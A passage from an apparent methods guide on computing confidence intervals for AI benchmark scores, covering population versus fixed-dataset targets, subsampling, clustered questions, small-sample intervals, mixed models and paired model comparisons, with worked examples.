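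*An Applied Researchers' Guide to Estimating Effects from Blocked Cluster Randomized Trials* (Miratrix, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these trials in education don't use a random sample of schools from a clearly defined population. Researchers who use the standard methods are therefore generalising to "a vaguely defined set of units" from which they could reasonably have drawn their schools. This is somewhat circular, because if the population is whatever would make the sample random, the interval is correct by definition, but readers can't tell whether the schools or questions they have in mind belong to that population.

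The objection is a serious point against anyone who reports the population interval without mentioning the assumption it rests on. But the fixed-dataset interval still doesn't answer the company's question. Even if that interval has zero width, the company would be unwise to expect exactly 80% accuracy on its own software.

It is also enough to assume that the questions are exchangeable, which is weaker than assuming that they were drawn from an actual list. Exchangeable means that shuffling them together with questions nobody has written yet would not change the probability of any pattern of results. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, an endless series of exchangeable questions behaves like independent draws from some unknown distribution, and μ is the average of that distribution. An evaluator who assumes exchangeability has no reason to expect the next batch of questions to be easier or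 harder than those in the benchmark. That is plausible if the same people write the next batch by the same procedure, but much less so if the next batch is whatever customers happen to ask, or if the benchmark's makers kept only questions that an earlier model got wrong.

Deming wanted evidence for assumptions of this kind. In 1941 he described the ideal case as drawing numbered chips, blindfolded, from a thoroughly stirred bowl. Measurements that behave like those draws are in a state of "statistical control", and he thought it took at least 100 readings to judge whether a process had reached it. Before that, he considered the theory behind the formulas "nigh helpless".

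The standard error can't provide this evidence. As Deming noted in 1975, the mean and the variance stay the same when any two observations swap places, so they can't show a trend. Evaluators can check whether the score changes with the date, author or topic of the questions. If a model does much better on old questions than on recent ones, evaluators have little reason to treat next year's questions as interchangeable with the whole set.

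It also helps to name the population. An airline wrote to Deming that nine of its new aircraft would have been through 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" by the time they entered service. Deming wondered how past tests could cover all future conditions, and resolved to have experts specify the range of conditions in advance and explain that the results would be valid only within it. "Programming ability" is about as vague as "all conditions". "Problems that this website will publish next year, solved in Python at the first attempt" is a population that someone could later sample to check the result. A narrow description makes the assumption more believable but the result less useful to people who want to use the model for something else.

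Naming the population also means deciding what stays the same from one imaginary benchmark to the next. Miratrix and colleagues treat the schools in their trials as a sample but the groups of schools, often districts, as fixed, because there are few groups and they aren't a sample from anything. Evaluators can treat the topics of a benchmark in the same way. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 90% of 50 algebra questions and 50% of 50 geometry questions right. If another benchmark of this kind might contain any mixture of the two topics, the usual formula gives 70% ± 9.0 points. If it would always contain 50 of each, only the variation within topics counts:

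1.96 × √(¼ × 0.9 × 0.1/50 + ¼ × 0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.081

The interval shrinks to ± 8.1 points, and the population is now "more algebra and geometry questions in equal numbers".

However evaluators describe the population, they still need judgement about the future. Deming insisted that no statistical method could extrapolate beyond the conditions of the test, and that only knowledge of the subject could. His point is broader than the objection that the population is imaginary. It would apply even to a benchmark whose makers had drawn every question at random from a real list, because that list would soon be out of date.

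### Reporting both intervals

An evaluator who isn't sure what the questions represent can report both intervals. Deming's example of a certificate for an electrical resistor shows why both are useful. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, could repeat its measurements of the resistor to within one unit in the fifth decimal place, but it certified the value only to within 0.005%, a range 50 times as wide. The owner needed the wider range because the certificate also had to hold when the resistor was compared with the international standard, and after it had travelled home and aged. The bureau had not tested this resistor for those effects, so it relied on many years of experience with similar ones.

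Research on treatment effects makes this distinction more formally. Imbens, in *Nonparametric Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Under Exogeneity* (2004), separates the average effect on the people in a study from the average effect in the population they came from. If researchers could see what happens to every participant both with and without the treatment, they would know the effect in the study exactly, but they would still be unsure about the population because they would know nothing about the people outside the study. Researchers can therefore have compelling evidence that a treatment helped the participants and no significant evidence that it helps the population. Imbens considers the result for the participants worth having in that case, especially when nobody knows whether they are representative. Similarly, the evidence that Qwen-Plus outperforms GPT-4.1 is compelling for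 Zhou and colleagues' programming problems but not significant for the population those problems came from.

When a sample doesn't represent a clear population, Miratrix and colleagues suggest that results for the study itself, combined with expertise and an understanding of how the treatment works, may be a stronger basis for generalising. For a benchmark, this would mean reporting the fixed-dataset interval and then arguing from the content of the questions that the result should carry over to similar ones. This is reasonable as long as the argument is included, because without it readers will probably take the narrow interval as a prediction for similar questions too.

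In a trial, researchers often can't separate the two intervals. Jerzy Neyman gave the reason in a 1923 essay on field trials, published in English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1990). When someone compares two crop varieties, the error depends on how closely their yields on the same plot would correlate. Nobody can measure that correlation, because a plot grows only one variety at a time. Neyman advised assuming that it is perfect, which may overstate the error. Abadie and colleagues explain that researchers still have no good estimate of how much a treatment's effect varies from person to person. Miratrix and colleagues find that, as a result, the choice between the two targets often makes little practical difference in their trials. The same standard errors serve for both, but are somewhat too large for the people in the study.

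Benchmarks don't have this problem, because an evaluator can give the same question to several models, and to each of them as often as necessary, and so can compute both intervals. Zhou and colleagues' measurements showed that the two can differ enormously. The choice of target therefore matters more for benchmarks than for the trials in which statisticians first studied it.

### Scoring a random part of a benchmark

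Evaluators sometimes draw questions at random to save money. Running one language model on all of HELM, a large set of benchmarks, can cost $9,337, according to a 2022 figure that Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) quote in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. An evaluator can instead score a random subset and use it to estimate the score on the full benchmark. The full benchmark is then a real population with a complete list of members, so the confidence interval for its score needs no assumptions about a superpopulation, as Kawano and colleagues stress.

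Suppose that the benchmark has N questions, that the model always gives the same answers, and that the evaluator draws n questions without repeats. Each mark in the subset has variance σ² = s(1 − s), where s is the score on the full benchmark. The marks aren't quite independent, because drawing an easy question leaves fewer easy ones for the rest of the subset. Any two marks therefore have a small negative covariance, c. To find it, imagine drawing all N questions. Their total is always the same, so its variance is zero:

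Nσ² + N(N − 1)c = 0, and so c = −σ²/(N − 1)

The average of n marks then has the variance:

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)c] = (σ²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The first factor, σ²/n, is the usual variance for independent marks. The second factor, (N − n)/(N − 1), is the finite-population correction. It is close to 1 when the subset is a small part of the benchmark and falls to 0 when the evaluator scores every question.

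Take a benchmark of 1,000 questions, of which the evaluator scores 200 and finds 140 right. The usual formula gives 70% ± 6.4 points. Multiplying by √(800/999), or 0.895, gives ± 5.7 points for the score on the full benchmark. With 70% right in every case, the half-widths for subsets of other sizes are:

| Questions scored | Full benchmark | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 points | 9.0 points |
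| 200 | 5.7 points | 6.4 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 900 | 0.9 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0 points | 2.8 points |

The population column assumes that the 1,000 questions are a random draw from a larger population. The variance is the sum of two parts, one from scoring only some of the benchmark's questions and one from the benchmark containing only some of the population's. For 200 questions, 5.7² + 2.8² is about 6.4². Scoring the remaining 800 questions would remove the 5.7 and leave the 2.8.

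The correction applies only to the choice of questions. If the model's answers vary and the target is fixed-dataset accuracy on the full benchmark, the variance is:

(σ_b²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1) + μ_w/(nR)

The term for run variance doesn't disappear when n reaches N. With a run variance of 0.06, as in the earlier worked example, scoring all 1,000 questions once still leaves an interval of ± 1.5 points. An evaluator who applied the correction to the whole variance would report ± 0. Abadie and colleagues make a similar distinction using the 50 states. Data on every state remove the uncertainty about a difference in average earnings between two groups of states, but not about the effect of a higher minimum wage, because nobody can see what a state's earnings would have been under the other law.

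Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, narrow the target further by fixing the runs as well. In their example, an evaluator plans five runs on each of 880 programming tasks, with the random seeds set in advance, and wants to estimate the average of all 4,400 results from only 1,100 runs. If the five results for each task always agreed, one run per task would give the exact average, but the evaluator can't tell from single runs whether they agree. Cheng and colleagues therefore run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the two results rarely differ, the remaining runs would probably agree too, so the interval can be narrower. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this method gave narrower intervals on average than drawing 1,100 of the planned runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

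When human grading is the main expense, evaluators can have people grade a subset of the answers, grade every answer automatically, and use the subset to estimate and correct the error in the automatic grades. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, show that the best linear correction multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the automatic and human grades. A correlation of 0.6 would make the interval 20% narrower. The finite-population correction still applies.

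All of these methods depend on the subset being random. Kawano and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't, using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated language models' responses. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The estimates stayed biased as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. Evaluators also often choose a subset deliberately, using other models' results to find the most informative questions. But according to research that Kawano and colleagues cite, none of the methods studied consistently beats the average of a random subset when the new model is more accurate than the earlier ones.

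## How is each interval computed, and when do the usual formulas fail?

Evaluators can compute either interval from the same table of results, which has a row for each question and a column for each run. For question i, p̂_i is the share of runs in which the model answered correctly. The score, s, is the average of p̂_i over all questions.

### Two intervals from one table

The population interval takes four steps:

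1. Compute p̂_i for every question.
2. Average them to get s.
3. Compute the variance of the question averages, v = Σ(p̂_i − s)²/(N − 1).
4. Take √(v/N) as the standard error and s ± 1.96√(v/N) as the 95% interval.

Miller recommends this method. It needs no separate term for run variation, because each p̂_i already includes the variation from its R runs. On average, v equals σ_b² + μ_w/R, the quantity needed for the population variance. The shortcut √(s(1 − s)/N) gives almost the same result with one run per question, but with several runs it makes the interval too wide, because it assumes that each question's score is 0 or 1. Miller found this mistake in the Llama 3 report, which used the shortcut even for scores that could be fractional.

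The fixed-dataset interval uses only the variation within each row:

1. Compute p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) for every question.
2. Average these over the questions and multiply by R/(R − 1). The result, μ̂_w, estimates the run variance.
3. Take √(μ̂_w/(NR)) as the standard error and s ± 1.96√(μ̂_w/(NR)) as the 95% interval.

The factor R/(R − 1) corrects a downward bias in p̂_i(1 − p̂_i). On average, p̂_i² exceeds p_i² by p_i(1 − p_i)/R, so p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) averages only (R − 1)/R times the question's true run variance, p_i(1 − p_i). With two runs, leaving out the factor would halve the estimate.

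The question variance is what remains of v after subtracting the run noise:

σ̂_b² = v − μ̂_w/R

This can be negative when the questions are almost equally hard, and evaluators then set it to zero. It was positive for all 16 models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions five times. It gets 50 questions right every time, 30 wrong every time, 10 right four times out of five, and 10 right two times out of five. Its score is 62%. The variance of the question averages is 0.198, so the population interval is 62% ± 8.7 points. Only the 20 questions with mixed results contribute to the mean within-question variance, μ̂_w = 0.05, which gives a fixed-dataset interval of 62% ± 2.0 points. Subtracting μ̂_w/5 = 0.01 from 0.198 leaves a question variance of about 0.19.

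One run per question is enough to compute the population interval but not the fixed-dataset interval. The population interval requires only the sum σ_b² + μ_w, which can be estimated from the variance of the marks across questions. The fixed-dataset interval requires μ_w by itself, but with R = 1 every p̂_i is 0 or 1, so p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) is always 0 and R/(R − 1) is undefined. Since σ_b² can't be negative, μ_w can't exceed the sum, so the population interval can also serve as a fixed-dataset interval, though it may be far too wide.

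Two runs still give only a rough estimate of the ceiling on repetition. On Zhou and colleagues' problems, the ceiling was typically about 1.3, and its 95% interval had a median width of 0.54 with two runs, 0.39 with three and 0.33 with five.

### The two-level bootstrap

Evaluators can also get the population interval by resampling, which is useful when the score is something more complicated than an average. Zhou and colleagues use this procedure:

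1. Draw N questions at random from the benchmark's N, with repeats allowed.
2. For each question drawn, draw R of its runs, again with repeats allowed.
3. Compute the score of this artificial dataset.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the scores.

Step 2 counts some of the run noise twice, because the question averages already include it. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, this widened the interval by at most 4.8%, which roughly offset the percentile bootstrap's tendency to give slightly too narrow an interval with 99 questions. The two-level bootstrap interval contained the population accuracy in 94.9% to 95.6% of the simulated datasets, compared with 93.5% to 94.8% when resampling only the questions and 92.7% to 94.9% for the four-step formula above.

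The cancellation depends on small run variance. If success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each question had two runs, the double counting would make the interval about 12% too wide. In that case, it is better to resample only the questions.

Keeping every question and resampling only its runs gives an interval for the fixed dataset. But with R runs per question, this method omits a factor of R/(R − 1) from the variance, so the interval is 11% too narrow with five runs and 29% too narrow with two. In the simulations, its coverage was 86% to 91%, compared with 91% to 95% for the formula.

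### Questions that share a source

All of these procedures treat the questions as independent draws, but in many benchmarks the questions come in clusters, such as ten about one text passage. One error in interpreting the passage may lead a model to get all ten wrong.

Clustered standard errors allow for this. Miller's formula adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/N²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s)(s_{j,c} − s)

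Here s_{i,c} is the score on question i of cluster c, and the sums run over every pair of different questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole passage, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results within a passage are unrelated, the products cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, ten on each of ten passages, and gets every question right on seven passages and every question wrong on the other three. The ordinary formula gives 70% ± 9 points. The clustered formula gives a standard error of 14.5 points and an interval of ± 28 points, the same as for ten independent questions, because the other nine questions on each passage add no information.

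Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

On DROP, the variance is about nine times what the ordinary formula gives, so its 9,622 questions provide roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, correcting for shared passages makes little difference. Miller concludes that the Llama 3 report's intervals for the reading benchmarks were probably too narrow.

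Clusters usually affect only the population interval. If the target is accuracy on the questions in the dataset, the passages are fixed along with the questions, so μ_w/(NR) needs no correction. The exception is when an evaluator puts several questions into one prompt, because the answers then come from a single run and share its randomness.

The formula can be applied to any grouping, so evaluators have to decide which one is relevant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tries several on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, for the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in its top ten. Random clusters left four pairs unresolved, half-subjects left five, and groups of equally difficult questions left all nine. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, explains why a grouping that changes the result may still be wrong. When Qiu treated the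 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level in the benchmark MATH-500 as clusters, the usual formula predicted the extra variation fairly well. But this variation disappeared when every simulated benchmark had the same mix of subjects and levels. Clusters should therefore be the units that a new version of the benchmark would draw afresh, which usually include passages but not difficulty levels.

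### Too few sources

Clustered standard errors need many clusters because they estimate the variation between sources from the sources in the benchmark. Qiu tested how badly they fail with few clusters, using GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems with many variants generated from each template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates but keeping the same mix of difficulty levels, and checked how often each interval contained the score on the whole collection.

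| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, bootstrap over templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the real spread more than tripled. Resampling whole templates helped a great deal, but with only ten templates it still missed 15% of the time. (The 99% in the top row is above 95% because 100 templates are a large part of the collection, and the ordinary formula has no finite-population correction.)

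SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. For 40 tasks from two repositories, a bootstrap over repositories had 53% coverage. For 40 tasks from a single repository, it had 0% coverage because every resample drew that repository and the interval had no width. The ordinary interval had 83% coverage for the single-repository tasks, since tasks from one repository resemble each other only slightly. Their median intraclass correlation was 0.034, compared with about 0.74 for variants of one template.

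Two sources are too few to estimate how much sources vary, so Qiu has the evaluator estimate the intraclass correlation ρ from earlier results and multiply the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of questions per source. For V = 10 and ρ = 0.74, the factor is 2.77, which raises the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. This correction brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated designs. For SWE-bench, the public results of ten earlier systems were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one. The correction worked less well for pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%.

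### Small benchmarks

The factor 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which describes an average score well only when there are many questions. The usual formula also estimates the standard error from the score itself, which makes it unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the formula gives a population interval of 100% ± 0. With 19 right, it gives 85% to 105%.

This happens often with strong models. A model with a population accuracy of 98% has a two-in-three chance of answering all 20 questions correctly, and whenever it does, the interval has zero width and misses the population accuracy. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the population accuracy at most 33% of the time.

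Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, drew 100 values of true accuracy at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 benchmarks for each value at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller benchmarks. The bootstrap was also unreliable, because if a model answers all 20 questions on a benchmark correctly, every resample is also all correct and the interval has zero width.

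They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Wilson's method, from 1927, doesn't estimate the standard error from the score. For every possible accuracy μ, it works out what the standard error would be if μ were true, and it keeps the values of μ that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors from the score:

|s − μ| ≤ 1.96 × √(μ(1 − μ)/N)

Solving for μ with z = 1.96 gives the interval:

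[s + z²/(2N) ± z√(s(1 − s)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

The 95% Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20, and 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. For 70 out of 100 it is 60% to 78%, almost the same as the 61% to 79% given by the usual normal approximation.

The Bayesian method first treats all accuracies between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After C right answers and W wrong ones, the distribution over accuracies becomes Beta(1 + C, 1 + W), and the interval contains its middle 95%. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 99.9%. The simulations somewhat favoured this method because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution it assumes, which guarantees correct average coverage. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the method's coverage generally remained at least as good as the usual formula's. Wilson's interval performed well without assuming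 any such distribution.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached similar conclusions from simulations of benchmarks with 15 to 100 items, some built from real evaluation results. Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval for right-or-wrong marks and strongly advises against the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items, because most versions produced intervals that contained the true value less often than claimed. Zhou and colleagues' two-level bootstrap reached 95% coverage with 99 questions, but only because of the double counting described above.

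Both the Wilson and the simple Bayesian interval require one mark per question. Using all N × R marks gives the pooled interval again, which is wrong for both targets. Arawjo's program evalstats includes a version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo has left reporting its validation to later work.

For a benchmark of 100 questions with a middling score, choosing the right unit matters far more than replacing 1.96√(v/N) with a better formula. Small-sample error that lowers coverage to 92.5% corresponds to an interval about 9% too narrow. Pooling five runs per question made Zhou and colleagues' intervals half the correct width for the population, and ignoring passages made Miller's interval on DROP a third of the correct width.

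### Mixed models

Generalized linear mixed models, or GLMMs, describe every result in the table with one equation. In a simple version, the success probability of model m on question i depends on the model's ability a_m and the question's difficulty d_i:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a_m − d_i

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which can take any value, so the equation never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. Each model has its own fixed ability, and the difficulties are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. "Mixed" refers to this combination of fixed and random quantities. Software estimates τ along with the abilities.

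Population accuracy is the average success probability over the bell curve of difficulties. It can differ considerably from the success probability on a question of average difficulty. A model with ability 2 solves such a question 88% of the time, but if τ is 3 its population accuracy is only about 72%, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones can raise it.

For its 2026 report, NIST applied this approach to 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). It compared three ways of computing the intervals. The simplest divided the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The second averaged several runs per question, as in the procedures above, and the third used a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM).

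On GPQA-Diamond, the three methods gave similar estimates of population accuracy, but the simple intervals were the widest and the GLMM intervals were the narrowest. The simple intervals were much wider than necessary for accuracy on the benchmark itself. Because the correct fixed-dataset intervals were narrower than the population intervals, some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's own questions but not in population accuracy.

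The GLMM's extra precision depends on its assumptions. Keller and colleagues found in simulations that it gives correct estimates of population accuracy more efficiently than the other methods, but NIST adds that the equation must suit the data. The simple equation above assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale and that any question hard for one model is hard for all. Evaluators can partly check these assumptions against the results, but even a perfect fit to 200 questions doesn't show that those questions represent the population.

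Evaluators can relax the assumption about difficulty by adding terms to the statistical model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a Bayesian GLMM to 29,923 results from 54 models on 1,117 tasks in nine benchmarks. The GLMM includes terms for models that do unusually well on a particular benchmark and for models that do unusually well there with a particular scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent.

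A GLMM also gives information that an average doesn't. The tested models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Results varied more between questions and less between runs on the table task than on the logic task, so extra runs would narrow the population interval less for the table task. NIST's difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, which might mean that people and models find different questions hard, or that the labels are wrong.

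### Hierarchical Bayesian models

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, extends the idea to several levels, with questions grouped into subdomains, subdomains into domains, and domains into a model's overall performance. The main benefit is partial pooling, where the estimate for a small group also uses data from the other groups.

Suppose a model's accuracy varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 70%, and it gets 9 of 10 chemistry questions right. The variance between subjects is 0.01, and the sampling variance for ten questions is about 0.7 × 0.3/10 = 0.021. The chemistry score therefore gets a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.021), or about a third, and the pooled estimate is about a third of the way from 70% to 90%, near 76%. With 1,000 chemistry questions, the weight would be 98% and pooling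 would barely change the score.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend their hierarchical model especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single agent task costs hundreds of dollars. In their first example, which is much larger, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model gave 95% intervals of 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. They describe these intervals as much wider than the conventional error bars, but those bars show one standard error and so are always about half as wide as a 95% interval. The usual 95% formula gives nearly the same intervals as the hierarchical model, 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%.

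The methods differ mainly in the overall score. A plain average over all answers is about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two domains' scores, and its interval spans both. It estimates a different quantity, performance on a typical domain, from only two domains. As with Qiu's two repositories, this provides very little information about how much domains vary, so the interval's width depends heavily on the prior, the assumption about plausible values that a Bayesian analysis starts from. Luettgau and colleagues argue that an explicit prior is at least open to criticism, and they recommend checking what results it implies before looking at the data.

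Luettgau and colleagues' equations use the same success probability for every question in a domain. This works in these examples because they include only the first run of each question. With several runs per question, the equations would need a term for each question; otherwise, the Bayesian analysis would have the same pooling error.

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) use a related approach for a single model with few runs. They assume that the success probabilities follow a mixture of Beta distributions, a flexible family that can put most of its weight near 0 and 1, and estimate the mixture from the number of successes on each question. With five runs on each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, their 95% intervals for measures of repeated success were 25 to 30 points wide. For all 20 models and all three measures, the interval contained the value from 80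 runs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the intervals allow for a new choice of problems but the 80 runs used the same 30. The intervals should therefore have contained the 80-run value much more than 95% of the time.

### A guaranteed interval for fixed questions

The formula for the fixed-dataset interval also has a small-sample problem. If each question's result is the same on all five runs, μ̂_w is zero and the interval has zero width. But a model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly gets it right five times in a row 77% of the time, so results on some of those questions may still vary on further runs. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, coverage was lowest, at 91.3%, when they used the variances of Qwen-Turbo, whose results rarely changed between runs.

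Ye constructs intervals whose coverage is at least 95% for any number of questions, any number of runs and any set of success probabilities. Suppose a model answers each question R times. For various values of k, Ye's method computes the share of questions that the model solved at least k times. Every possible distribution of success probabilities implies an expected value and a variance for each of these shares. The method discards the distributions whose expected values are too far from the observed shares. As in Wilson's interval, the allowed distance depends on the variance that each distribution implies. The interval for any quantity, such as the average success probability or the share of questions that the model solves at least half the time, extends from its smallest to its largest value among the remaining distributions.

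The variance must be calculated with the questions held fixed. Let q be the expected share of questions with at least k successes, and P_k(p) the chance that a question with success probability p has at least k successes. Each question would contribute a variance of q(1 − q) if the questions were redrawn each time, but fixed questions contribute only P_k(p)(1 − P_k(p)) on average. The difference is the variance of P_k(p) across questions, by the same law of total variance that separates σ_b² from μ_w.

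The gap is largest when a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, as in Ye's extreme case. Then q(1 − q) is 1/4 for every k, while the variance for fixed questions is zero. For a distribution that Ye fitted to a public collection of repeated attempts, the variance for fixed questions at 128 runs was typically 6% of the variance for new draws. A method that assumes new draws still has valid coverage for the fixed questions, but its margins would be about four times as wide as necessary.

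The guarantee is useful because an ordinary bootstrap that plugged in the observed success rates had too little coverage in 41 of Ye's 135 simulated settings. But it can also make the intervals wider. Compared with those from AMARI, an approximate method without such a guarantee, Ye's intervals were wider at 32 runs, about as wide at 128, and narrower at 512. On real data, Ye's intervals were wider than AMARI's up to 128 runs, the largest number tested.

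Ye also measured the cost of extending the guaranteed interval to the population, by adding a margin for the choice of questions. The quantity here is a smoothed version of the share of questions that the model can solve at all, on simulated benchmarks of 1,000 questions:

| Runs per question | Fixed dataset, Ye | Population, Ye with added margin | Population, AMARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 14.9 points | 25.3 points | 12.3 points |
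| 128 | 6.0 points | 15.1 points | 6.5 points |
| 512 | 3.2 points | 12.2 points | 5.6 points |

These are full widths. Even if every success probability were known exactly, the population interval would have to be 5.7 points wide, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. At 512 runs, AMARI's interval is about that wide, while the extended interval is more than twice as wide. An evaluator who wants the population interval is therefore better off using a method designed for it than enlarging the fixed-dataset interval.

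For some quantities, such as the share of questions a model has any chance of solving, there is no useful upper limit for either the fixed dataset or the population behind it. If a model fails a question on all 128 runs, its success probability may be zero, or it may be one in a thousand. The data can therefore set a lower limit on the share but can't rule out that the model could solve nearly all the questions.

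### What to state beside the score

Most benchmark papers don't use any of these methods. According to a survey that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 papers reported any statistics. When a paper does report an interval, readers can't interpret it from its width alone, because ± 2 points may be an excellent interval for the fixed dataset or a badly wrong one for the population.

A report should first state whether its interval is for the fixed dataset or the population behind it. It should also state which unit the standard error or bootstrap treats as independent, because resampling runs, questions or passages gives a different interval in each case. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters alongside N and the standard error. When runs are repeated, the report should also give the number of runs, R, and Zhou and colleagues would add the estimates of μ_w and σ_b² and the intraclass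 correlation.

*Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026), a paper on turning questions into database queries, does this in a few lines. It specifies 10,000 question-level resamples and explains that the intervals cover the sampling of questions within a single run, not run-to-run variance. It reports the range of three repeated runs separately and states that this range is not a confidence interval.

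A complete statement for the model in the worked example could be: "The model scored 62.0% on 100 questions from 100 separate sources, with five runs per question. The 95% interval is ± 8.7 points for similar questions, based on the variation between question averages, and ± 2.0 points for these 100 questions, based on the variation between runs." If the evaluators also publish each question's source and number of successes, readers can compute intervals for a different target or choice of clusters.

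## How should two models be compared on the same questions?

Evaluators often care less about a model's exact accuracy than about whether it is better than another model. If both models answered the same questions, evaluators can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question. These paired differences contain information missing from the two totals. A model that leads by three points may be slightly better everywhere, or it may win many questions and lose nearly as many.

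### Shared difficulty cancels

Let s_{A,i} and s_{B,i} be the shares of R runs in which models A and B get question i right. The paired difference is:

D_i = s_{B,i} − s_{A,i}

Its average over the N questions, D̄, is the difference between the two scores.

If the target is the difference on the fixed dataset, only the runs vary. The two models' runs are independent of each other, so their variances add up:

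Var(D̄ | questions) = (μ_{w,A} + μ_{w,B})/(NR)

If the target is the difference in the population, the true difference p_{B,i} − p_{A,i} also varies from question to question. Calling its variance ω² gives:

Var(D̄) = ω²/N + (μ_{w,A} + μ_{w,B})/(NR)

ω² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2Cov(p_{A,i}, p_{B,i})

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' question variances. The covariance is positive when the same questions tend to be hard for both models, and an unpaired comparison leaves it out. ω² measures how much the gap between the models' chances of success varies from question to question. If B is three points more likely than A to succeed on every question, ω² is zero however much the questions differ in difficulty, and the intervals for the fixed dataset and the population are the same. Variation in the gap widens only the population interval, because the fixed dataset has the same questions in every repetition.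 Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not in the population, as NIST observed.

How much pairing helps depends on the correlation between the success probabilities. If both models' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each has a question variance of 1/12. An unpaired comparison adds the two to get 1/6. With a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 1/24 and ω² is 1/12, so pairing halves this part of the variance. (Miller gives 1/9 for this example, but that value corresponds to a correlation of one third.)

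Evaluators can compute the population interval by applying the four-step procedure for a single score to the differences D_i. For the fixed-dataset interval, they estimate each model's run variance and add the two. If the questions share sources, the clustered formula also works on the differences.

To estimate ω² itself, evaluators have to subtract the run noise, (μ̂_{w,A} + μ̂_{w,B})/R, from the variance of the D_i, as they do for a single score. Wang tested this on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 by drawing five of about 1,000 available answers per question. Without the subtraction, the typical relative error was 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions, because the bias doesn't depend on the number of questions.

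### Three points ahead, in two ways

Suppose two models always give the same answers to 200 questions. A gets 140 right and B gets 146, so B leads by 73% to 70%. The same totals can come from very different results:

| | B gains 26, loses 20 | B gains 6, loses none |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | 140 |
| Only B right | 26 | 6 |
| Only A right | 20 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 34 | 54 |
| Difference on these questions | 3 ± 0 points | 3 ± 0 points |
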